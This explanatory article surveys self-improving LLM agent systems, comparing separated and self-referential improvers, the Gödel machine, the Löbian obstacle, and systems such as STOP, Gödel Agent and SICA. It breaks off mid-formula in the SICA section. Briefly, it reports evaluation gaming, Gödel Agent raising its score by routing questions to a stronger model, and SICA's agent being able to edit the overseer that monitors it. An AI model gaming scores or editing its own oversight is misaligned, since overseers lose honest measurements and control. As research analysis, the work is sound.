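# Self-referential and separated designs in self-improving LLM agent systems

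## What separates a self-referential design from a separated one?

An LLM agent is a program that calls a large language model (LLM) in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a command line or a file editor, to carry out a task. In a self-improving LLM agent system, an LLM rewrites an agent's program, tests the result, and continues from the versions that score well. In a separated design, one program (the improver) edits another (the task agent). In a self-referential design, the improver is part of the program it can edit, so an edit can change how the system makes later edits.

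The idea predates language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. It can change any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote). Practical software cannot supply such proofs, so LLM systems instead run the changed program on a set of tasks and look at the score. Most work on the subject is very recent. Of the 1,250 papers on AI self-improvement from 2024 to 2026 that Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, 74% appeared in 2026, although their search favoured new papers.

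### Agents, harnesses and frozen weights

The harness, or scaffold, is everything in an agent except the model's weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools, tracks state and runs the loop. Ren and colleagues express the same split as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

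Nearly all self-improving agent systems change Σ and leave θ fixed. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) defines the goal as finding the harness H that maximises J(M, H) for a fixed model M, where J(M, H) is the average score over the tasks and the randomness of the agent's runs.

Convenience explains much of this. Ren and colleagues observe that changes to a scaffold are usually faster than training and easier to undo, whereas training takes a lot of computation and changes the model's behaviour broadly. A harness is also text that both a person and the agent can read. Li, Li and Li (2026) add in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* that much of an agent's performance depends on how its code handles tools, context, search and checking. They therefore accept a harness as a proper target of self-design even when the weights stay fixed.

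However, a model's ability limits how much it can gain from changing its harness. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a single frozen model rewrote its own harness for a set of text-based games. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI and by 33.0 on Crafter. New harnesses did not improve progress on NLE, a version of the dungeon game NetHack that was beyond the model's ability.

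A few systems also train the model. *SIA* (2026) describes one that improves the harness until the gains level off, then updates the model's weights. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes HASE, which trains a model whose actions include solving the task and editing the harness.

### One round of improvement

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from an agent meant to read a research paper and predict whether a conference accepted it. The agent made one call to the model and returned the reply unchanged. Its replies were not in the format the scoring code required, and it scored 0.0 on the test set.

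At the start of each round, the system runs this agent on ten training papers and saves the results. The improver then receives the locations of the agent's code and earlier evaluation results, along with the number of rounds left. It also has a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. In the logs, it might find that the agent replied with a paragraph of praise when the scorer required a single word. It would then change the prompt to ask for the decision in a fixed format and add a function to extract that decision from the reply.

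The system runs the edited version on the ten papers. If at least one prediction is right, the version is tested on the full set of 100 training papers; otherwise it scores zero on the papers it was not tested on. Any version that still runs is added to the archive, a collection of earlier versions from which new ones can branch. A poor score only makes a version less likely to be chosen as a starting point later. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a stricter rule, where an edit must pass regression tests (checks that existing functions still work) before it reaches the active harness.

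The rise from 0.0 in such a round is little evidence of skill in judging papers. Zhang and colleagues call the zero an interface failure and say that part of the early improvement came from learning the task's interface.

The loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode, simplified here from the algorithms that Zhang and colleagues give. In the first version, the original improver makes every edit:

```
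archive = [(agent_0, evaluate(agent_0))]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = select_parent(archive)
    child  = agent_0.modify(parent, archive)
    score  = evaluate(child)
    if child runs: add (child, score) to archive
```

In the second, the version that the system has just picked edits itself:

```
archive = [(agent_0, evaluate(agent_0))]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = select_parent(archive)
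    child  = parent.modify(parent, archive)
    score  = evaluate(child)
    if child runs: add (child, score) to archive
```

The two loops are identical except that the first calls `agent_0.modify` and the second calls `parent.modify`. Suppose round five produces a version with a better routine for reading logs. The first loop stores that routine in the archive but never runs it, because `agent_0` still does the editing. The second loop runs it whenever the system picks that version, or a descendant that has kept the routine, as the parent. In the second loop, a version that has damaged its own editing code will also use the damaged code on its children. The parent is always the newest version unless the system has an archive, in which case it may be an older one.

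Parent selection, the rule behind `select_parent`, does more work than its single line suggests. Zhang and colleagues give each archived version a weight and draw at random in proportion to it:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + exp(-10 * (score - mid)))  *  1 / (1 + children)
```

Here `mid` is the average score of the three best versions, and `children` is the number of working versions that a version has already produced. If `mid` is 0.6, a version that scores 0.6 and has three children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/4, or 0.125, while one that scores 0.5 and has no children gets about 0.27. The weaker version is roughly twice as likely to be selected, which keeps the search from concentrating on a version that scored well early.

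### Two properties, four combinations

Self-referential and separated designs differ in whether the improver can change during a run. Whether the improver and the task agent share one program is a separate question, and either property can occur without the other.

In some systems, the improver is separate from what it improves and stays as its designers wrote it. ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) uses an improver, called a meta agent, to search over agent designs written as code. Meta-Harness uses an outside coding agent that reads earlier harnesses, their scores and records of their runs, and then proposes a revision.

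The hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues are at the self-referential extreme. Their task agent and improver form one program, which may edit any part of itself. *FreeEvolve* (2026) lists several earlier systems that moved in this direction. STOP applies an improver program to its own source code, while Gödel Agent and SICA let coding agents modify their own code.

The mixed cases show why it is useful to consider the properties separately. Zhou builds three layers: a harness that plays the games, an evolver that rewrites the harness, and a meta-evolver that rewrites the evolver's strategy. The improver is editable but remains separate from what it improves, and the code that runs the top layer stays frozen. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) describes MetaSkill-Evolve as having one set of skills for tasks and another that governs failure analysis, budget allocation and revision,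 with both sets evolving.

Zhang and colleagues built the opposite mixture, one program with a fixed improver, as a control. It is the first loop above. Each version contains both roles, but the improver's code in later versions never makes an edit, even if it has changed.

| Do both roles share one program? | Can a run change the improver? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | ADAS, Meta-Harness |
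| No | Yes | Zhou's three layers (below the frozen top), MetaSkill-Evolve |
| Yes | No | the control run by Zhang and colleagues |
| Yes | In part | Darwin Gödel Machine, Self-Harness |
| Yes | Yes | hyperagents, Gödel Agent, SICA, STOP |

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which hyperagents extend, needs its own row. One coding agent solves the benchmark tasks and also edits its own code, so its way of editing changes from version to version. Before each edit, however, a handwritten step examines the agent's code and its past results and produces an instruction saying what to improve. No version of the agent can alter that step. In the pseudocode, it would add a line:

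```
    instruction = handwritten_step(parent)
    child       = parent.modify(parent, instruction)
```

DGM's classification in the table depends on the task. On coding benchmarks, one agent can both perform the task and improve agents, because editing an agent is itself coding. For tasks such as paper review, Zhang and colleagues had to keep the coding agent as the improver and add a separate task agent.

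Self-Harness is intermediate for a different reason. The model proposes edits to the harness it is running under, so each accepted edit also changes the harness it uses to make the next proposal. But the surrounding procedure, which groups failures into patterns and tests the proposed edits, does not change.

Sharing a model is different from sharing a program. Zhou uses the same frozen model in all three layers, but each layer has its own memory and editable code. In DGM's runs on the Polyglot coding benchmark, according to Li and colleagues, the same agent program used two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit itself and o3-mini to solve the benchmark tasks.

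### What normally stays outside the editable boundary

Every working system has an editable boundary, a line between what it may rewrite and what it may not. For hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues put prompts, output parsing, tools, memory, error handling and control flow inside the line, for the task agent and the improver alike. Outside it they leave:

- the underlying model
- the evaluator, meaning the tests, metric or judge that scores each new version
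- the task data
- the budget of rounds
- parent selection, except in one preliminary experiment

Their reasons are safety, keeping runs comparable, and preventing evaluation gaming, which means raising the measured score without improving at what the score was meant to measure.

*HERA* (2026) gives a similar list for an optimiser that edits harnesses. The optimiser may rewrite prompts, memory, skills, control logic and the harness's own tools, but it may not change the environment's tools, the task specifications, the scoring rules, the data splits or the execution budgets. Both lists rule out changes to the evaluator, the data and the budget.

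Parent selection is the part that most readily shifts from fixed to changeable. In Zhou's system, the evolver's strategy includes choosing which ancestor to start from and which candidates to keep, and the meta-evolver can rewrite that strategy. This layered design with separate roles therefore leaves parent selection more open to change than hyperagents do in their main experiments. SIA and HASE train the model, so it can change too. HASE also explores repairs to the evaluation part of the harness, so even evaluation is not fixed in every system.

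### Where the definitions disagree

The surveys of 2026 describe a harness in much the same words. They part ways over what makes a system self-referential.

Ren and colleagues use the broadest definition. They treat self-improvement as self-referential by nature and divide it into two modes. In the indirect mode, an agent's own runs yield data or feedback that a training procedure uses to update the weights. In the direct mode, the agent edits its prompts, memory, tools or control logic. By this definition, a model that learns from its own outputs through a training script that never changes would count as self-referential. Their survey also contains a narrower idea, in which an agent may store a reusable routine for editing itself and then improve that routine, so that the improver evolves along with the system it improves. This is close to the last row of the table.

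Another survey of 2026, *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), writes self-evolution as an update rule:

```
S_next = U(S, trajectory, feedback)
```

The survey sorts systems by what S contains, where S holds the memories, tools or code that can evolve. The improver, U, stays fixed in a separated design, while a self-referential design stores at least part of U in S, where it can be edited. Sorting by S alone therefore groups both designs together whenever they edit the same kind of code.

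In their survey, Chen and colleagues divide the field by whether a system is improved against a fixed, external evaluator. Bounded self-refinement has such an evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement does not, and it also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Shared code plays no part in this distinction. Hyperagents are hard to place because their machinery changes but their evaluator does not. Since the division depends on the evaluator, they seem to belong on the bounded side, with nearly everything else in that survey, although they are about as self-referential as current systems get.

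Li and colleagues define recursive self-design by four criteria: an inspectable target system, an AI-driven process that modifies it, selection by feedback, and retained descendants from which later rounds can start. Both pseudocode loops meet these criteria as worded, including the one whose improver never changes. But Li and colleagues rate ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves populations of programs, lower on the last criterion because its improvement engine is not the main thing that evolves. The definition does not require the engine to be the main thing that evolves, so their ratings apply a stricter notion, which seems to be the one they intend.

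Sources disagree most sharply about DGM. *Learn Like Humans* (2026) groups it with "fully self-referential" approaches because its agents modify their own source code. Zhang and colleagues also list it as self-referential, but they class it with systems that depend on a fixed, handcrafted mechanism at the level of the improver. Both descriptions are accurate but partial, so a comparison between "self-referential" and "fixed" designs can put the same DGM result on either side. *FreeEvolve* avoids this problem by describing designs by the width of the improver's edit surface, which is a matter of degree.

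*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which complete self-modification requires the improving unit to be able to recover and modify an adequate description of its own relevant structure. An agent with access to its source files plausibly meets this requirement for its harness. If the unit includes the model, an agent with frozen weights does not meet it, because the agent can neither read nor change those weights.

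Other definitions depend on results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite a survey by Ye and colleagues that counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it gets better at making further improvements. In their own audit, Chen and colleagues distinguish changes to the improver from changes to the evaluator, and warn that an editable improver is not necessarily more effective. Source code can show whether an improver can change. To find out whether it changed for the better, they propose a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and budget, then compares the agents each produces.

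## Why merge the improver with the agent it improves?

The usual argument for merging is that a fixed improver limits what a system can discover. Adding a second improver to revise the first only moves that limit up a level, and so would adding a third. A program that can rewrite all of itself, including the code that does the rewriting, needs no further level. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to motivate hyperagents, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is its most exact version.

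The first two steps hold up reasonably well, though in weaker forms than their wording suggests. Most of the theory depends on the third step, which supports less than its defenders conclude from it.

### What a fixed improver limits

An improver that writes Python can in principle write any agent, even if the improver itself never changes, because Python can express any computation. But the improver's design limits which agents it is likely to try before the budget runs out.

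A fixed improver can still severely limit a system. Universal Search, Leonid Levin's algorithm, tries out candidate programs on a fixed schedule. For problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, its running time grows at the best possible rate, but the schedule also slows it by a constant factor. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) puts this factor at typically far more than 10^1000. The algorithm can't use anything it finds to shorten the schedule. A fixed LLM improver should be slowed far less, because an LLM starts from much better guesses than blind enumeration does, but it also can't use what it finds to improve its own search.

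How much a system loses by keeping the improver separate depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues call the handwritten instruction step of the Darwin Gödel Machine a bottleneck. Improvements in coding can partly make up for it, but improvements in other skills may not. They give the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which does not teach it to edit its own code.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) make the general case for merging the two in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*. Metacognition here means monitoring and adjusting one's own learning, which includes knowing what one can do, planning what and how to learn, and judging whether the plan worked. They call it extrinsic when a loop designed by people controls these decisions, and intrinsic when the agent makes them.

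Extrinsic loops are likely to fail when the tasks change or when the agent outgrows the loop. For example, a loop that trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers needs tasks with checkable answers, so it may not help with learning fine motor control. And if a system learns from answers it has checked itself, progress slows once it gets better at producing answers than at checking them.

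Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, chooses its own next task and stores new skills as Python functions. It outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum written by an expert. However, Voyager's method for acquiring skills never changed, so the result supports letting an agent choose what to practise but does not test an editable improver. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that few if any systems revise how they learn, and that their hypothesis still needs systematic study. They favour dividing the work between people and agents, because a fully self-directed agent could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values.

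The step itself is also too broad. If any fixed part that limits a system were unacceptable, hyperagents would be unacceptable too, because they keep the model, the evaluator and the budget fixed. A more defensible claim is that designers should allow changes to whichever part limits the system most. That part will sometimes be the improver, but in Zhou's NetHack experiments it appears to have been the model.

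### Adding another level

Zhou's three layers also illustrate the second step, because the code that runs the top layer stays fixed. A fourth layer could edit that code, but its own code would then be fixed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding layers leads to an infinite regress.

The regress is real, but it is decisive only if the goal is to have no fixed level. A designer who wants a better agent can stop at two levels if a third adds little.

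The number of benchmark runs required will usually limit how many levels of improvers are practical anyway. Suppose that judging a task agent takes one run, and that judging an improver means judging ten of the agents or improvers it has produced. Judging an improver of task agents then takes 10 runs, judging an improver of improvers takes 100, and the next level takes 1,000.

Merging the levels does not remove this extra work. When a merged program edits its own editing code, the value of the change shows only in later versions, which still have to be run and scored. The hyperagent loop mostly avoids this work by not measuring editing skill directly. It selects parents using task scores, so a version that edits better but solves the tasks no better gets no immediate credit.

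### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine so that it could rewrite any part of its own software. The initial software has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, acts in the environment. The proof searcher looks for proofs that some rewrite of the software would be useful.

A utility function defines "useful". The standard choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present until the end of its lifetime:

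```
u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + ... + r(T)  |  s, Env ]
```

Here `s` is the state of the machine (including its software), `Env` is the state of the environment, `r(t)` is the reward at time `t`, and `T` is the end of the lifetime. Other utility functions also work, as long as they can be written formally.

The software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the computing resources each instruction uses, the designers' assumptions about the environment, the utility function, and the initial software itself. A program can contain a description of itself without paradox, just as it can print its own source code.

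A rewrite then happens as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each gets computing time in proportion to a probability set in advance, and the time allowed doubles from one phase to the next.
2. One of these programs writes a candidate rewrite, `switchprog`, and tries to prove something about it.
3. A checking routine inspects the last line of the proof. It accepts only a "target theorem", which has the form `u(switch at time t1) > u(do not switch at time t1)`.
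4. If enough time remains before `t1`, the machine hands control to `switchprog`. This program may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher, though not values that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

The right-hand side of the inequality matters most because "do not switch" means that the current software keeps running and searching for other rewrites. So the machine changes itself only when changing now is better than waiting for anything it might find later. Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem from this. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, the inequality would be false, and consistent axioms would not yield a proof of it. The theorem holds relative to the given axioms, utility function and initial searcher.

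A proof only has to establish which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, the proof may be short if a rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

Schmidhuber uses the same inequality to answer the worry about further levels. The utility of a rewrite covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, so it already includes the rewrite's effect on later rewrites and on whatever those make possible. One proof covers improvement, improvement of the improver, and so on upwards, so all the meta-levels are, in his phrase, "collapsed into one".

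He also considers whether the machine could give itself a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards. It could adopt a new utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the present one. If the present function is based on real reward, the machine would not normally find such a proof for a function that pays out imaginary reward.

This proof requirement lets the Gödel machine include its own standard of success in what it can edit. An LLM system has no such proof, which is a good reason to keep its evaluator where the system cannot change it. Even the Gödel machine's guarantee covers only the utility function as written, so if the designers formalise the wrong goal, the machine will preserve it.

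### Why the proof condition is impractical

A Gödel machine has to ignore any rewrite that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber accepts that some useful rewrites have no such proof within the axioms, and that others have proofs too long for a real machine to find. He replies that people face the same limits. This reply is unconvincing for software, because engineers seldom prove that a change to a program is an improvement. They run the changed program and keep the change if it works.

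In the paper-review example, the improver told the agent to give its decision in a fixed format. Before making this edit, a Gödel machine would need to prove that the new prompt raises expected future reward, which means deriving how a large neural network will respond to new wording on papers it has not seen. Nobody has a practical way to do this. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that improvement is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can correctly judge every possible rewrite.

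The Löbian obstacle is a further difficulty that more computing power would not remove. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, a repeating pattern they called tiling.

Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and it is considering a successor that would do the same. It cannot predict every proof the successor will find, so it needs to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the statement "if T proves X, then X", then T already proves X. If T proved that statement for every X, it would therefore prove every X, including false ones. The agent could safely approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but each generation would then be weaker than the one before.

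Attempts to get around the obstacle can go wrong in the opposite direction. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found that some naive approaches let an agent in one logical model put off an important task forever, roughly because it can always reason that a later version will do it. Other approaches leave the agent unable to justify "even obviously safe rewrites", according to the abstract released by their research institute, MIRI.

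How much this affects a Gödel machine probably depends on the rewrite. A rewrite that makes the searcher find the same proofs faster requires little extra trust, but one that changes which proofs it will find seems to require more.

The obstacle applies only to agents that demand proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

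A proof in a Gödel machine covers all the later rewrites that a change will influence. Schmidhuber had earlier used a weaker rule, the success-story algorithm, which undoes past self-modifications unless reward has come in faster since they were made. It takes long-term effects into account, but only those that have already happened. LLM systems replace proof with benchmark scores, which cover only the versions that were tested. The argument for collapsing the levels of improvement into one depended on the proof's wider coverage, so LLM systems can still rewrite their improver but lack the Gödel machine's reason for expecting the rewrites to help.

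### Doing without an outside optimiser

Later work tries to keep the self-reference without the proofs. In ordinary meta-learning, one algorithm learns how to learn, but a person still designs the algorithm that trains it. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) looks for neural networks that don't need this outer algorithm, called the meta-optimiser.

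They compare two kinds of network. A self-referential network can update all of its own variables, weights included. A memory network has fixed weights and can update only its memory:

```
self-referential:  phi, y = g(phi, x)
memory:            h, y   = f(theta, h, x)
```

Both networks take an input `x` and produce an output `y`. At each step, the self-referential network replaces its variables `phi`, while the memory network replaces `h` and keeps its weights `theta` fixed.

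Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude that the self-referential network and the memory network can represent the same functions if an outside algorithm sets the starting values. A large enough memory network can store a copy of `phi` in `h` and imitate every step of the self-referential network. This weakens the regress argument, because a fixed mechanism with an editable memory can behave exactly like one that rewrites itself. Having some fixed code does not in itself limit what a system can become.

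The difference appears when no outside algorithm updates the network, because any variable the network cannot change itself then keeps its initial value. Fitness monotonic execution is proposed for this case. It starts from a random network that modifies itself as it runs, stores the resulting versions, and directs the changes only by giving more running time to versions that earn more reward.

They tested the method on small problems:

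- **Two-armed bandit.** One option always paid 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the network always chose the better option. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well.
- **Cartpole.** In this task a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps.
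- **Changing bandit.** When the two options swapped at random intervals, the network adapted if it received its past rewards as input. It failed to adapt without them.

The Cartpole result is the most relevant because it suggests that selection favoured networks that were better at modifying themselves as well as better at the task. But the evidence is thin. The tasks are tiny, the comparison used five random seeds, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe their evaluation as minimalistic. They also leave open whether the selection rule is itself a minimal meta-optimiser. Although the method removes the designed improver, it keeps a designed selection rule that stays fixed throughout a run, much as parent selection does in the main hyperagent experiments.

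### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that self-improvement needs more than permission to edit. They start from John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. His self-reproducing machine consisted of a part that acts and a tape that describes the whole machine.

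Some researchers propose that self-improvement lasts only if a system can simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change, a capacity they call introspection. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can have access to its own complete source code. They use this theorem to construct an introspective self-improving program and prove it equivalent to a Gödel machine under a suitable definition of equivalence.

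The theorem removes a possible objection to merging by showing that a program can, in principle, work on a full description of itself. Whether today's LLMs fall below a threshold is much less certain. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang consider them only "quasi-introspective" and point out that self-improvement loops tend to level off. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers but stops improving after a few attempts.

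Poor feedback would explain the same pattern. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the evaluator is more reliable, with formal verifiers the most reliable and a model's unaided judgment of itself the least. A loop that can describe itself well could therefore still stall because it cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones. Nobody can yet say where the threshold lies, because there is no agreed measure of an LLM's complexity.

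### Does improvement compound?

Much of the appeal of merging is the idea that a better improver will make still better improvers. To see how much this could matter, suppose a system gains 2 points in its first round. The table shows its total gain if the gain per round then stays the same, grows by 10% each round, or shrinks by 10% each round.

| Change in the gain per round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
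|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Grows by 10% | 12 | 32 | 115 |
| Shrinks by 10% | 8 | 13 | 18 |

Self-modification can produce the pattern in any of these rows. An edit to the improver affects every later round that uses it, so a good edit can raise later gains and a bad one can lower them. It is hard to tell from the early rounds which row a system is on, because only 4 points separate the fastest case from the slowest after five rounds, and noise on a small benchmark could easily hide that difference. The middle row could not continue to its end on a test marked out of 100.

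Gains can also shrink while the improver is getting better, because easy problems tend to be solved first. Suppose, for illustration, that each round's problems are 20% harder than the last. With a fixed improver, the gain falls to 1/1.2 of its previous size each round, and 20 rounds yield about 12 points. If the improver can be edited and becomes 10% more effective each round, the gain falls to 1.1/1.2 instead, and the total is about 20 points. The editable improver is clearly worth having here, although progress slows in both cases.

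Yampolskiy (2015) draws a distinction that matters when reading claims about recursive self-improvement. Weak self-improvement optimises within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the capacity to improve, so its gains could compound. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this classification and find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. Zhang and colleagues report improvements in the improver itself, but say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating progress.

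### Does the improver have to share a program with the agent?

The argument gives a good reason to make the improver editable, but little reason to put the improver and the task agent in one program.

The regress arises because each improver needs another improver to edit it. An improver that can rewrite its own code doesn't need another one above it, even if the task agent it improves is separate, because the task agent doesn't edit anything.

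An improver can also change without editing itself. For example, two improvers can edit each other, with no fixed improver above them. Escher-Loop, described in a later section, likewise keeps the roles separate while letting its improvers change.

The argument for merging requires a closed loop of editing, but that loop can pass through two programs as well as one. When A and B edit each other, changes to A eventually come back to A through B. A defender of merging might answer that A and B together form one self-referential system. In a broad sense they do, but this concedes that the improver and the agent can be separate programs.

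There are also practical reasons to share a program. When the task is coding, a better file editor helps the agent both solve problems and edit agents, though two separate programs could get much the same benefit from a shared library. A merged program can also change how work is divided between the two roles, for instance by moving a routine for analysing errors from the improver into the task agent. But a bad edit to shared code can damage both the task agent and the improver.

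Testing whether it is better to merge the improver with the task agent or keep them separate would require an editable improver in both arms, with the task agent inside the improver's program in one arm and outside it in the other. Zhang and colleagues use their control run to compare editable with fixed improvers, which does not settle that question.

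## How do coding agents that rewrite their own code work?

A program that uses an LLM to edit code can also edit its own code. STOP, Gödel Agent, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which appeared between 2023 and 2025, all do this. They differ mainly in which version of the program makes the next edit and in what happens after a bad edit.

| System | What a run can edit | Which version makes the next edit | What happens to a new version |
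|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | one improver function | the newest | the best of several candidates replaces the old version |
| Gödel Agent | the agent's code in memory, while it runs | the one now running | it takes effect at once, and the agent may later undo it |
| SICA | the agent's whole codebase | the best so far | it joins an archive, whatever its score |
| DGM | the agent's whole codebase | one drawn at random, with better odds for high scores | it joins an archive if it can still edit code |

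### An improver that takes itself as input

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts from a short Python function that improves other programs. The function takes a program, a utility function that scores programs, and a language model. It prompts the model for several better versions of the program, scores each one and returns the best.

Nothing in this function depends on what the program is for, so the program can be the function's own source code. The function then needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use what they call the meta-utility: run the improver on a set of ordinary tasks and average the scores of the programs it returns. In simplified form:

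```
def meta_utility(improver):
    total = 0
    for utility, program in tasks:
        better = improver(utility, program, model)
        total += utility(better)
    return total / len(tasks)

repeat for a set number of rounds:
    improver = improver(meta_utility, improver, model)
```

The last line runs the improver on its own code and replaces the improver with whatever it returns. The model weights, the tasks and the meta-utility stay fixed.

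The main test task was learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of 10 bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in some hidden set of positions is odd or even. The program must predict the labels of new strings from examples, a few of which are mislabeled. Guessing would score 50%. With GPT-4, the original improver produced programs that scored about 61%. The average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement.

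Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, performance started slightly higher, at 65%, but then fell, and only 12% of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Performance fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open-weight model, because most of its edits were small and harmless, such as changes to the documentation.

An edit can look good on the tasks and still be bad for self-improvement. For example, GPT-3.5 proposed making random replacements in a program's lines, each with a low probability. This rarely damaged the short task programs but was more likely to break the improver, which was longer. STOP keeps only one improver at a time and has no way to return to an earlier one, so a bad round can also spoil later rounds.

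The gains with GPT-4 carried over to other problems. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it on five new tasks without further changes. It beat the original improver on all five, but by very different amounts. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem. The prompts used during self-improvement never described the parity task, which helps to explain why the improver did not become specialised to it.

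The improved versions were mostly better search procedures. One version, after ten rounds, kept the three best solutions, usually refined those, and sometimes asked the model for more varied attempts. GPT-4 also proposed genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, both standard optimisation methods. Zelikman and colleagues did not think the results were better than what experts could build by hand.

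STOP therefore gives early evidence that an LLM can improve the code that calls it. It is far from an agent that can work on a software project, because it edits one function and has been tested only on small algorithmic problems.

### Rewriting a program while it runs

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that changes its own code while running. Python lets a running program replace one of its own functions, a technique called monkey patching. The next time the program calls that function, the new code runs.

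The agent consists of a policy, which answers the task questions, and a learning algorithm, which makes the edits. A run can change both.

The model chooses among four basic actions: reading the agent's code, testing the current policy on a set of validation questions, replacing some of the code, or calling the improvement function again. This last action takes the place of an ordinary loop. Each new call uses the latest definition of the function, so an edit to the improvement procedure applies from the next call onwards.

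Each edit takes effect immediately, without a separate rule to accept or reject it. The model then looks at the validation score and chooses whether to continue from there or restore an earlier version. In 100 trials on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, performance fell temporarily in 92% of trials, and 14% ended below their starting point. The agent also stopped unexpectedly in 4% of trials, typically because it had broken the code it needed to make further edits, a failure more specific to self-reference.

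When an action fails, the program passes the error message to the model before its next decision. Without this mechanism, the final MGSM score dropped from 64.2% to 49.4%.

Yin and colleagues also mention coding, but their four main benchmarks cover reading, mathematics, general knowledge and science. The table compares Gödel Agent with its starting policy, which prompts the model to reason step by step, and with Meta Agent Search, the ADAS search method, which has a fixed improver. All the tests used GPT-3.5.

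| Benchmark | Starting policy | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Only the difference on MGSM is clearly larger than the margins of error. The figures for the other methods also come from the ADAS paper, and Gödel Agent and ADAS differ in more ways than whether the improver can change. The table is good evidence that Gödel Agent improves on its starting policy, but weak evidence that it did better than ADAS because its improver is editable.

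In a second set of runs, which had no restrictions, the MGSM score reached 90.6%. Most of that increase came from the agent sending questions to a stronger model, GPT-4o. An agent that can choose its model can raise its score without improving its own design.

One of Gödel Agent's tasks was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In one run, after six failed attempts to improve its LLM-based method, the agent replaced that method with an ordinary search algorithm and solved every puzzle. In other runs, it kept using the LLM and added code to check the answers. It also edited its own improvement procedure, for example to collect more detailed error reports. The experiments do not isolate whether these changes to the procedure made its later edits any better.

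### Letting the best version make the next edit

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) point out that their system, SICA, starts as a general coding agent, unlike STOP and Gödel Agent. SICA can open and overwrite files, run shell commands and hand parts of a job to sub-agents. An overseer, a second LLM process, checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or off task and can cancel its work. The agent may edit all of this code, including the overseer.

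In each round, SICA runs the newest version of the agent on a set of benchmarks and stores the results in an archive. It then finds the best version so far. That version reads the archive, chooses an improvement and edits its own code to make it, which produces the next version.

"Best" takes speed and cost into account as well as accuracy:

```
utility = 0.50 * score
        + 0.25 * (1 - min(1, cost / 10 dollars))
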